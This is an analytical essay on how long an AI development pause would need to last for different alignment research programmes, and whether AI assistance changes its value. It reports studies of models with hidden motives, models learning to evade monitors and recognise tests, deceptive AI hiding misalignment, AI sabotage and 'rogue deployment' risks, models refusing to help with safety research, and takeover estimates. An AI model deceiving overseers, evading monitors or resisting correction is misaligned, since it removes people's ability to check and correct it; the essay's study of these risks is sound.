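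Halving a research programme's funding would not necessarily halve its speed. If the programme consists of serial steps that a few people can carry out, it might continue almost unaffected as long as those people stay. Losing them could slow it by more than the average funding cut suggests, because their replacements might need years to learn what they knew. Funding could also rise if companies moved idle capability researchers to safety work.

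Funders can also change their plans as the pause unfolds, although the example assumes they decide everything at the start. If the pause begins today and collapses after one year, Programme 2 has only three years left, which isn't enough to finish. Its funders can stop at once and move the staff to work that fits the remaining time. With the uncertain five-year pause, stopping in such cases cuts the average cost of Programme 2 from about 6.2 years of funding to 4.3, without reducing its chance of success.

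A long programme is a better bet if its funder can stop it early, especially if the most expensive stages come late. Once the pause has lasted three years, its chance of reaching five has risen from 37% to 67%, so paying for a large laboratory is much safer. Waiting also reduces the risk of working on the wrong thing. Ord thought in 2014 that specific research done far in advance could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. But a funder who starts too late on steps that must be done one after another may lose years that later spending can't recover.

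If the pause seems likely to end early, funders could try to speed up the research. Cutting Programme 2 from eight years to seven would raise its expected gain from 0.11 to about 0.135, while lengthening the average pause from five years to six would raise it to 0.13. Shortening the programme by a year may well be easier than persuading rival governments to hold back for another year, but only if more people or better equipment can save that much time.

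## Which research programmes need months, years or decades?

Real research programmes seldom have a timeline as definite as Programme 2's eight years. Most researchers give no completion date, and the few published dates are closer to guesses than to schedules. Even so, the step that nobody can hurry sets a rough minimum. For an outside audit, that step may be a few weeks of reading and questions, while one way of raising human intelligence requires waiting for children to grow up.

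Suppose again that dangerous AI is three years away, at the end of 2029, and that each year of pause delays it by a full year.

### Months: evaluations, audits and safety cases

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In an audit, investigators look for problems in a model or in a company's claims about it. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. METR, Apollo Research, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI companies' own teams all do some of this work. They mostly study existing models, so they could start on the first day of a pause.

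Reviewing a safety argument can be quick. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) published an outside review on 12 March. Anthropic had given the reviewers an unredacted copy and other material, which probably saved time.

Good evidence takes longer to produce. In another report that February, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument too, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for them to reveal much more. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, which is weak evidence for a claim about catastrophe.

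The slow step is writing tests that are hard enough for the newest models. A pause helps because no stronger model is released to saturate the new tests while the pause lasts. Six months would probably be enough for a new round of tests and several outside reviews. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a complete safety case would take, and the time must depend on how dangerous the model is.

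Finding flaws that a model hides is harder. *AuditBench* (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and compared tools for detecting them. Tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did best overall, though tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models. The way the behaviour was trained in strongly affected how hard it was to find, and tools that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. Nobody knows which kind future frontier models will resemble, so a tool that does well on all 56 could still miss hidden flaws in those models. The AI investigators also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence they already had.

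Safety tests become less useful as models learn about them. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, reports that training data describing evaluations makes models score as safer on benchmarks, and that data describing monitors teaches models to evade them. One remedy is to replay real conversations with users, which measures misbehaviour more accurately. Companies could easily do this during a pause, since they already have the conversations.

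Tests and audits finished during a three-month pause would still be useful afterwards, but they would reveal much less about the next generation of models than about the current one.

### Years: interpretability and the science of training

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. At its most ambitious, it would let inspectors check a model's goals directly instead of guessing at them from its behaviour. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares this to an MRI scan. In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between spring 2030 and spring 2035. If dangerous AI is due at the end of 2029, a pause would have to last at least four months to reach the earlier date and more than five years to reach the later one. Amodei thought that a lead of one or two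 years over China could decide whether the scan essentially works in time.

Anthropic also set a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In May 2026 it was still far from that goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction.

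Researchers tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, and less than 3% of the time without it. That is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed, on a fairly old model. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success, ten independent attempts would include the right answer about three times in four. The auditor would then have to recognise it among up to ten candidates, which may be harder.

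The tool has also been useful on models that had not been deliberately given flaws. Its descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and false claims about a model's reasoning are hard to catch. They also take too much computation to produce for every step of a long conversation.

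Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a few more years would make such tools highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural testing. Models store many concepts in overlapping form, every tool makes errors, and it is hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system. He still wants interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, and his doubt does not extend to what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

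If Amodei is right, ending a pause a year before researchers have a working scan could be a serious loss. If Nanda is right, human researchers may never develop one, and each extra year somewhat improves the chance of catching a deceptive model. But Amodei also thinks partial progress helps, because every advance makes problems easier to diagnose.

Researchers build a model with a known flaw, see whether a tool finds it, improve the tool and try again on a different kind of flaw. No single step needs to take years, and a full cycle might take weeks or months. The total time depends on how many cycles they need before anyone should trust the tool on a model whose flaws are unknown, and *AuditBench* gives reason to expect many.

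A science of training would make some of this detective work unnecessary. The goal is to predict, before a training run, how the choice of data and rewards will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. Anthropic's 2026 research includes a "persona selection model", which treats an AI assistant as a character that training selects from the many a model has learned to imitate. The company has also built an AI agent that corrects safety failures by retraining models with little human help. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports that alignment training carries over to new situations better when it uses varied contexts and teaches models why to behave in a certain way, not only what to do.

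These regularities are useful, but they don't yet amount to a theory that could show in advance that a training method is safe. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Sam Bowman writes that a deep understanding of alignment could "easily take many years", and that companies may not be able to wait. He expects them to make do with detecting misalignment in early systems and correcting it. This plan requires much less time, but it depends on detection, and an audit that finds the hidden motive only 15% of the time is unreliable.

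The slowest step in a science of training is probably the training itself. Researchers can study small models quickly, but they have to train large ones to learn whether a result holds at that scale. The rules of a pause could therefore block the research that the pause is meant to allow time for. Under the MIRI researchers' draft agreement, for example, nobody could repeat even GPT-4's training run. Interpretability researchers could continue with existing models, but researchers studying training would have to use small models or get an exemption.

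In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects developers to need several halts on the way to superintelligence. They may have to restart some training runs with a different design, and the delays would add up to more than a few months. He also points out that a capable, misaligned model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so researchers would lack the quick feedback that lets engineers fix most other technologies by trial and error.

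If a pause ended halfway through this work, developers could immediately use any better training methods it had produced. Relying on a half-finished scanner would be riskier, because a company might take a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

### About a decade: theories and proofs

Some researchers want to know why an AI system is safe, not just that it passed every test. They work on mathematics, mostly in small groups, and none of the three programmes described here appears to have a published completion date. The estimate of about a decade is inferred from the number of difficult steps that must be done in sequence, and it could easily be too short.

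Vanessa Kosoy leads one of these programmes, the learning-theoretic agenda, with a small group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. She is trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents, systems that learn about the world and act to achieve goals. With such a theory, researchers could define exactly what it means for an AI to be aligned and then prove that a particular design meets that definition.

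One early obstacle is that any real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in. Standard theories of learning often assume that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers, which is impossible if the agent cannot even represent the whole world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set *C* of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each plan π by its worst case:

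value of π = the minimum, over all distributions μ in *C*, of the expected utility of π under μ

Suppose an agent sees an endless string of digits in which every second digit is zero and the others follow no pattern it can grasp. It can learn the hypothesis "every second digit is zero", which doesn't constrain the other digits, and use it to make guaranteed gains without a correct model of the whole string.

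That still leaves much of the agenda. Researchers also need a formal account of how an AI could learn what a person wants, an alignment method they can prove works under reasonable assumptions, and algorithms efficient enough to compete with today's models. Each part depends on definitions from earlier parts, so hiring more mathematicians would help only up to a point. If the pause ended after five years, developers might have no way to apply the theorems proved by then to a large language model.

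The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, starts from neural networks like those in use today. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million random inputs would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the numbers inside the model, using a formal explanation of how the model works.

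The method starts by treating the parts of a calculation as independent, then corrects the estimate for each connection found between them. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, the first estimate is that both fail one time in a million. If both can fail for the same reason, the estimate rises sharply. A formal explanation is, roughly, a collection of such corrections that a computer can use.

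ARC has tried related ideas on small language models. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both worked better than random testing. The unfinished programme has therefore produced a practical gain, although the better method was less like a formal explanation. The hardest step may be explaining large models, which could have too many relevant connections for any manageable explanation to include.

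The third programme is the design of AI with provable safety properties. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general approach in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a mathematical model of the world in which the AI will act
- a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will lead only to acceptable outcomes, or will do so with high enough probability

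Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded such work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. AI has made it much quicker to find and check proofs, so the first two parts probably determine the minimum time needed. A proof covers only what the model describes. If the model leaves out the possibility that an AI could persuade an operator to switch off a safeguard, even a flawless proof offers no protection against it.

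This approach could produce useful partial results because some tasks are much easier to model than others. Researchers might verify a system that balances an electricity grid many years before one that does open-ended scientific research. A short pause could leave some industries with very reliable AI without making general-purpose AI any safer.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes the plan's best-case outcome in similar terms. Developers would replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. Even the people who wrote the plan aren't confident that developers would achieve this. In the interview, Kokotajlo says that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that vast numbers of fast, honest AIs doing research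 could do it in a few years, once they exist.

According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares expects that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks that if modern methods can't lead to safe superintelligence, the honest conclusion would be to back off, but that people are unlikely to listen. A ten-year pause could then end with wide agreement on a solution that doesn't work. This risk is a good reason to value proofs, which others can check, though people could still agree on a model of the world that leaves out something important.

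### Decades: smarter people and time to reflect

Few groups work on Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of raising human intelligence to solve alignment. One is the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes research on ways for parents to choose their children's genes. Several companies already sell embryo screening that includes predictions of intelligence.

Screening alone would have a limited effect. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by at most about 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred by about 19. Much larger gains would require editing many genes at once, or growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells so that scientists could select over several generations in the lab. Neither is yet an established, safe procedure for humans.

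Carlsmith's estimate of more than a decade looks low for any method that begins with embryos. If scientists need five years to develop a method, the first children are born a year later, and those children start serious research at 25, their work would begin in year 31. With a thirty-year pause, dangerous AI would arrive in year 33, leaving them two years to solve alignment. With a ten-year pause, it would arrive in year 13, when the oldest would be seven. Some of the children might also choose not to work on alignment.

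Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown how to do it on anything like this scale. Another possibility is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a human brain, perhaps much faster than the original. The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* suggests that this might take three to five years once fairly powerful AI is available, with an effort that could cost trillions of dollars. The roadmap gives this estimate with "very low confidence", and a halt at today's level might rule out the AI help it assumes.

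If the pause ended early, an embryo programme would lose nearly all its value for alignment. Work on adults or emulation might at least improve neuroscience, but an incomplete emulation couldn't do alignment research.

A very long pause would also give people time to think about what future to aim for. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time before making irreversible choices. MacAskill has suggested this could take as long as a million years. Nobody has a serious estimate of how long would be enough. Philosophers have argued about some of the central questions for more than two thousand years, and people may need to live with a new moral idea for a generation before they can judge it well.

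The long reflection doesn't necessarily require a pause in AI, as long as people can avoid irreversible choices by other means. In Plan A, the public and governments debate which values AI should have while the technical research continues. Around 2040, aligned AIs take final control of the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks that waiting would then be much safer, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure they have solved everything.

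This works only if the AIs protect people's ability to change their minds. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter worries that religious believers will ask AI assistants to keep them faithful for ever, and that others will feel pressure to do the same. Replying to another commenter, a co-author says that AIs might be able to solve the philosophical problems, but that making them competent enough may be very difficult. The co-author also wishes the team had thought about this more carefully. If AIs can't solve these problems, the case for a period of human reflection before superintelligence becomes much stronger.

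A thirty-year pause would cover only a small first part of the long reflection. But even a few years of debate could produce agreement on some limits, such as a rule against giving AI values that nobody can later revise.

### What the AI 2040 roadmap would attempt

The alignment roadmap shows how much plans change when time is short. It draws mainly on the ideas of Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen and is written for Plan C, in which a careful company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) allows two to nine months for Plan C, one to three years for Plan B (in which the US government secures the extra time), and ten years for Plan A.

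With only months to spend, the company would keep improving its models until they could automate both AI research and safety work, and pause there. It would then rely on three kinds of experiment that give fairly quick results:

1. **Control evaluations** test whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get round them.
2. **Misalignment analogies** are models that scheme or misbehave in ways that resemble the feared problem, so that researchers can try out remedies.
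3. **Behavioural tests** check whether models do good, honest work on tasks where mistakes are hard to spot.

If the results were good enough, the company would hand the development of later AI over to these models. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect this to be very safe. The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Building good enough experiments could be most of the work, and the company might run out of time before repeating them often enough to learn from them.

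Mathematical theory has a small, unexpected role in such a short plan. The roadmap suggests testing whether AI can rediscover unpublished results from groups such as ARC and MIRI. An unfinished theory could therefore help test how well AI does research, even if it never produced an alignment method.

One to three years would allow many more rounds of the same experiments and give interpretability researchers time to check the results in other ways. Whole brain emulation still looks very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

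Plan A's ten years allow a different sequence of work. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AIs watching one another. They then use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to create expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Vast numbers of those AIs then do alignment research, and the last stage is to build systems that people can understand thoroughly or prove safe. Under Plan C, the company hands over power before anyone attempts that last stage.

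Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort. The plans also differ in government cooperation and safety spending, so the extra time accounts for only part of the gap. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

### What each pause could make possible

The total time includes the three years before dangerous AI would arrive without a pause.

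| Pause | Total time | What it could make possible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 years | A new round of tests and several outside reviews | Inference from METR's review times and how long new tests take |
| | | A reliable "MRI" only if it comes at the early end of Amodei's range | Published estimate, with dates worked out from it |
| 3 years | 6 years | A reliable "MRI" if it comes by about the middle of Amodei's range | Published estimate, with dates worked out from it |
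| | | Better training methods, but probably no full science of training | Inference; Bowman says only "many years" |
| | | Verified AI for a few narrow tasks, and partial theories | Inference |
| 10 years | 13 years | All the stages of Plan A, if AI does much of the research | Published plan |
| | | A serious attempt at theories of agents, formal explanations and provably safe designs | Inference; no published completion dates |
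| 30 years | 33 years | About two years of work by the first researchers enhanced as embryos | Inference, assuming a method is ready in five years |
| | | Theories that need a new generation of mathematicians | Inference from Soares's view of how theories develop |
| | | A small part of a long reflection | Inference; no agreed length |

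## Is a year of pause worth more when stronger AI can help with the research?

Ten years would be enough for all the stages of Plan A only if AI did much of the alignment research. Today's models could do less of that research than their successors, so the timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Tom Davidson thinks a pause would plausibly be ten times as valuable once AI can help significantly with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He would prefer an international pause that starts in two years to one that starts now, though he calls his views very tentative.

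If a pause came later, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and those systems could do a large share of the work. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, and he wants a slowdown mainly to leave time for research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Nick Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress once human-level AI exists.

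### Belrose's case against pausing early

In the 2023 debate on pausing, Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback. People rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so developers have to repeatedly observe and correct its behavior. A pause would have limited researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers would have had little left to learn from it.

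Belrose also argued that alignment researchers had, in a sense, already lived through a pause, because until GPT-3 appeared in 2020 they had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They spent that time on theory, philosophical debate and small experiments, and in her view achieved very little. MIRI admitted that its research had failed, and many researchers came to see Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which an AI learns a person's goals by helping them, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Belrose feared that another pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories became accepted because nobody could test them.

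The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few people worked on alignment before 2020, which could explain much of the slow progress. One commenter also pointed out that if MIRI was right about how hard alignment is, we should have expected it to fail, and its failure gives no reason to trust newer methods. Astral Codex Ten reports a long argument over Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Belrose considered the book badly outdated, but Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

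Belrose was probably right about GPT-4. Amodei also thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and Davidson thinks pausing soon after GPT-4's release would have produced almost nothing useful. But this is a much weaker argument against pausing now, because researchers would still have today's models to study. These models recognise safety tests and sometimes misbehave in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

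Better models might also give misleading feedback. Belrose took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going well, but Steven Byrnes and others suspected that the same training could produce an AI that says nice things to the people who control it while pursuing other goals. If so, a late pause would give researchers systems that are more relevant to study but also better at deceiving them.

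### Waiting for the right moment

The "surgical pause" that Scott Alexander describes would begin just before developers build dangerous AI and last as long as their lead allows. If American companies were about to build it and China were two years behind, the companies would pause for just under two years. The leading company could do this alone, though it would gain more time if others joined. With an American lead of at most a year, a surgical pause without China would have to be shorter than a year.

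The main problem, as Alexander acknowledges, is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters of the idea recommend being very cautious about both. This makes sense because a government that pauses six months too early leaves researchers with somewhat weaker models for those months, while pausing six months too late could allow an irreversible catastrophe.

Davidson's factor of ten would justify a considerable risk of never getting a pause. Suppose a government could either be sure of a one-year pause now or wait for a better moment, with only a one in five chance of getting the pause then. Waiting is twice as good on average if the later year is worth ten times as much, but worse than pausing now if it is worth only three times as much. A plan to wait therefore depends heavily on the factor of ten, and Davidson gives no calculation for it.

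An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued in 2023 that a later pause could last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen political support for it. A commenter replied that pausing would also mean giving up more as AI became more useful. Carlsmith mentions that AI may make it easier to create biological weapons before defences catch up, which is a reason to pause early.

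Governments might be able to pause more than once. One person who replied to Davidson suggested that an early pause could set a precedent and build the institutions for a later one. Davidson agreed this was possible, but worried that people would be less willing to pause again if the first pause produced nothing useful. Governments could avoid this by using the first pause for work that doesn't need stronger AI, such as building tools to inspect data centres, which they would need for a later pause anyway.

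Some alignment theory doesn't need frontier models either. This removes a reason to wait, but it isn't by itself a reason to pause early, though it is often offered as one. A one-year delay gives a mathematician the same extra year whether it comes in 2027 or 2029, and the early year is better mainly because it is more certain.

### Greenblatt's two-year pause

Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, debated the value of a late pause online in 2025. Barnett put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within thirty years at about 4%, and he was very sceptical that a one-year pause would reduce it much. Like Belrose, he thinks good safety research depends on a feedback loop between development and real-world use. He also thought one well-known tradition of theoretical research had done almost nothing to make existing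 AI safer.

Greenblatt replied by defending a different kind of pause, which would last two years and begin around the time AI could automate all safety-relevant work. Companies would stop raising the general capability of their systems, but could still find new uses for them and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. This answers part of Barnett's objection, since people would keep learning from real-world use.

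Greenblatt estimated that such a pause would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by about a half or a third. He put that risk at about 30%, so the reduction would be 10 to 15 percentage points.

Greenblatt mainly wants the pause because AI might go from the level of human experts to far beyond it in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Developers would then have only a few months with AIs capable of taking over safety research before having to rely on them. That would leave little time to learn from mistakes, so an unrestricted race could break Barnett's feedback loop too. Greenblatt would pause only if such a jump looked likely and alignment was still unsolved. He would aim for at least two and a half years between expert-level AI and AI far beyond that level.

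Greenblatt bases his estimate on how much more research developers might do with a pause. They might spend a few months on the problem with about 7% of their effort if there is no pause, and two years with about 70% if there is one. He counts this as ten times the serial time and ten times the effort during that time, or a hundred times as much research.

The first factor of ten depends on reading "a few months" as about two and a half. Greenblatt also gives a range of 3% to 20% for the share of effort that would go to safety without a pause. The table shows results for other values. Its unit of safety research is one month of a developer's entire research effort, and the pause adds 24 months with 70% of effort going to safety.

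| Without a pause | Safety research without a pause | Safety research with the pause | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months at 7% | 0.17 months | 17 months | About 100 times |
| 4 months at 7% | 0.28 months | 17 months | About 60 times |
| 12 months at 20% | 2.4 months | 19 months | 8 times |

These increases leave out earlier research. Greenblatt expects a lot of it, but thinks it may not transfer well to much stronger AI. If the part that does transfer is worth 1.7 months of full effort, ten times what developers would do in the first row without a pause, the pause multiplies the total by about ten instead of a hundred.

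Even this smaller increase could halve the risk. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic law, every doubling of effort brings the same benefit. If the effort needed could fall anywhere within a millionfold range, each doubling adds about five percentage points to the chance of success. The pause would then reduce takeover risk by about 17 points in the first row and 12 in the last. Greenblatt's figure of 10 to 15 points therefore doesn't require much optimism about research.

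But the gain depends on both factors together. The risk in the first row would fall by less than five points if the pause happened but the share of effort stayed at 7%, or if developers raised the share to 70% without pausing. A law that stopped companies from training stronger models but let them use the spare chips to serve customers could therefore lose most of the benefit.

The calculation also assumes that all of the risk comes from too little research. If some of it comes from developers who would ignore the results, more research cannot remove that part. The calculation may also understate how much research would happen without a pause, because the AIs doing the work would keep getting stronger.

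Barnett and Greenblatt differed little on the chance of extinction, which Greenblatt put at about 6%, and more on how fast AI would improve. Barnett also feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would centralise power. Greenblatt thought a sudden jump in AI would centralise it much more, because the rest of the world would have no time to react, and that a slowdown would make an AI-assisted coup less likely.

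### How much faster AI makes research

Events in 2026 support Greenblatt's concern about speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

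If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, a one-year pause now would be worth two years at the old pace, far less than Davidson's factor of ten. His argument for waiting therefore depends on AI becoming much more helpful than it is today.

That could happen soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that extrapolation is right, a government that planned to pause in two years would be too late.

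AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed its own experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, meaning it could match the expert's score with less than half as much computing power spent on successive experiments. It cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt.

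This kind of efficiency matters for a pause because a team that chooses better experiments needs to run fewer of them in a row. AI could then save serial time as well as supply more researchers. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The models are also reaching good results sooner, with efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not shown a similar acceleration.

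The same speed makes it easy to miss the right moment for a pause. At the recent rate, efficiency of this kind would have risen by about 80% in the eleven weeks METR spent on its assessment. If an evaluator waited for a thorough report before recommending a pause, the company could already have replaced the models the report described.

Hall and Myers point out in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that AI has advanced most in mathematics, where it is quickly solving very complex open problems. Mathematicians can state a goal exactly and check whether a proof reaches it. Under those conditions, AI may greatly speed up work that seemed to need years of human effort.

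### Whether the speed carries over to alignment

These abilities could speed up alignment theory once researchers know which theorem they want proved. If Kosoy's group or ARC had a precise statement, AI might prove it quickly and a computer could check every step. A programme that appeared to need a decade could then become much shorter, and would benefit from a frontier model after all. But finding the right theorem is the hard part. Mathematicians knew what Fermat's Last Theorem said for centuries before anyone proved it, whereas there is no agreed mathematical definition of an aligned AI. A computer can confirm that a proof follows from a definition, but it can't check whether the definition captures what people want.

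Experimental work raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes having AI work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This setup is meant to resemble people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Researchers can score attempts at such a problem because they can look up the right answers, which they might not be able to do with a real superintelligence.

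Other safety questions are harder to score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give the example of detecting deception, which depends on knowing what a model believes and intends. They tested whether AI could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

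Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons on which the researchers felt confident and tended to agree, but still expected disagreement in almost a quarter of cases. When experts often disagree about which research is promising, it is hard to train an AI to choose well or to notice when it has chosen badly.

AI seems to have similar trouble choosing questions in other fields. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read research up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test is somewhat unfair to AI, since a brilliant idea that nobody else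 had in 2026 would score badly. *TasteVal* avoids this issue by giving every model its research problem in advance.

People could choose the questions and leave the rest to AI, but their work would then set the pace. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work *s* times, and researchers have to do the rest themselves at the usual speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The next table assumes that AI makes its part of the work 20 times faster.

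| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times |

AI would have to speed up about 95% of the work to reach Davidson's factor of ten. That may be realistic for building and running safety tests, where people could mostly review the results. But even half might be optimistic for working out what alignment means. If AI sped up only half of that work, a one-year pause would give the equivalent of less than two years of research without AI, however many AIs were available.

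AI could even slow some research down. The person who asked Davidson about several pauses worries that AI may become better at producing convincing arguments than at making progress in fields such as philosophy, where answers are hard to check. Researchers would then spend part of the pause sorting good ideas from bad ones. Davidson is more optimistic about philosophy and strategy, because progress in them needs only thought and doesn't have to wait for experiments.

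### Whether AI that can help is already too dangerous

Plan A relies on AI at about the level of the best human experts to do most of the alignment research. Many people who prefer a complete stop think an AI able to do the hard parts would already be too dangerous to trust. A defender of Plan A replied that people could plausibly control such AIs well enough to get vital work out of them, but was not confident. If control failed, the plan would fall back on enhancing human intelligence. The defender had also taken part in war games in which international agreements often broke down, and so wanted as much safety research as possible done while an agreement lasted.

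In another online discussion, one participant thought it likely that AI would pose significant risks before it did much to speed up the most important alignment research. Another replied that AI was getting better at coding and mathematics faster than it was becoming misaligned or able to sabotage work unnoticed. The second view has held up fairly well for capability research, which AI has helped speed up at Anthropic without a catastrophe. But alignment research is different because a misaligned model has a reason to sabotage a test that would expose it, while it has no obvious reason to sabotage a faster training method.

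There is little evidence of such sabotage so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, which may be better at recognising tests and hiding sabotage.

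METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more worrying. Between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. That falls far short of a takeover, but a company that used such agents for alignment research would need to check their work carefully, which would take up the human time that AI was supposed to save.

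The best AI to use for the research also depends on how long the pause can last. One participant in the same discussion gave rough figures for three hypothetical AIs. The weakest makes research 10 times faster and carries a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe per year. The stronger two speed up research more but are much riskier. The last two columns show what it would take for each to do twenty years' worth of human research.

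| AI | Speed of research | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 2 years | 0.4% |
| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |

A longer pause can partly substitute for stronger AI. The strongest AI finishes the research first but carries about six times the total risk of the weakest. Governments don't need to build the strongest AI if they can hold a pause for two years, but if they can manage only six months, they must either accept the higher risk or settle for a quarter of the research.

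The participant drew a different lesson, that good management matters more than the length of the pause. Someone has to choose which AI to trust and decide what to do when the evidence about its safety is unclear. The participant thought good management could make safety research more than ten times faster than bad management, and would prefer one year under Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, to three under the average head of an AI company.

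This assumes that at least one of the AIs is safe enough to use. If even the weakest is untrustworthy, as some people think, good management would not help, and alignment research would have to proceed at human speed.

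## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

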